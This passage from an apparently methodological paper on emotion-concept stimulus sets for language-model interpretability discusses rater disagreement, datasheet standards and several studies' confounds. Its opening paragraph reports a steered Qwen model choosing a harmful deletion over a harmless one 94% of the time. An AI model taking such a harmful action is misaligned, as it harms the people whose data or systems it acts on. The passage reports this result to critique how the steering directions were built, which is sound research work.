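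The stimulus set matters when a concept is used to explain a model's behavior. In *The Pain Axis*, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one. When steered with the pain direction, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Random and fear directions of the same length led to far fewer harmful choices, so the effect isn't caused by just any disturbance. But the paper's standard recipe builds the pain direction by comparison with all the controls and the fear direction by comparison with neutral sentences, so the two directions differ in more than pain and fear. A stricter test would steer with directions built from the same comparison set.

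### Raters who disagree

People will disagree about some texts, especially about arousal, but averaging reduces the effect of this disagreement on the measured imbalances. If individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.63. Over 120 texts, the standard error of an emotion's average falls to about 0.06.

Decisions about single texts are much less reliable. A text with a true rating of 6.5 will score below the cutoff of 6 about one time in five, so a failed text gets ten more ratings before anyone rewrites it.

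The release should include individual ratings as well as averages, because the pattern of disagreement is useful too. If half the readers call a character afraid and the other half call her excited, the text is ambiguous and should be rewritten or dropped, but the average won't show this. If readers agree on the emotion but use the arousal scale differently, the text is probably fine.

### What existing standards leave out

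The best-known documentation standard is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, dataset creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what people should use it for. Bender and Friedman's data statements, from the same year, describe the language variety and the people who produced and annotated the texts.

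Stimulus sets should have this documentation, but it would not reveal most of the confounds in the table. These standards mainly describe a dataset as a whole, while a concept direction depends on differences between groups within it. A datasheet could accurately give the average length of 205,200 stories without showing that the desperate ones are longer than the calm ones. The standards also don't call for a comparison set, because most datasets don't have one.

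Among interpretability datasets, Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* comes closest to what is needed. Each text has an identifier, an emotion, an intensity, a domain and a word count, and the matched texts are linked. Keeman says the set is not meant for uses such as training emotion classifiers or making clinical decisions, and warns that the neutral versions of positive stories may simply be less engaging. The set lacks ratings by other people, and Keeman names a replication by several clinicians as a priority.

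Other recent guidance covers single steps. Barenholtz recommends a static-vector baseline, which addresses vocabulary, but static vectors can't detect every confound. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with confounding concepts. Their three tests can find some of these concepts, but not all.

Hollowell's later study of six Gemma models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, shows how to set decision rules in advance. Before collecting data, he decided that a difference between two correlations would have to be at least 0.15 to count. He also labels each analysis by when he specified it, and says which grading rules he set only after seeing each model's values.

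His rules apply to differences between models, not to the stories. When he resampled the stories, the valence correlations varied by only about 0.003, but every resample came from the same writer and the same 100 topics. Resampling therefore can't measure how much the correlations depend on the writer. Testing that would require stories from a second writer.
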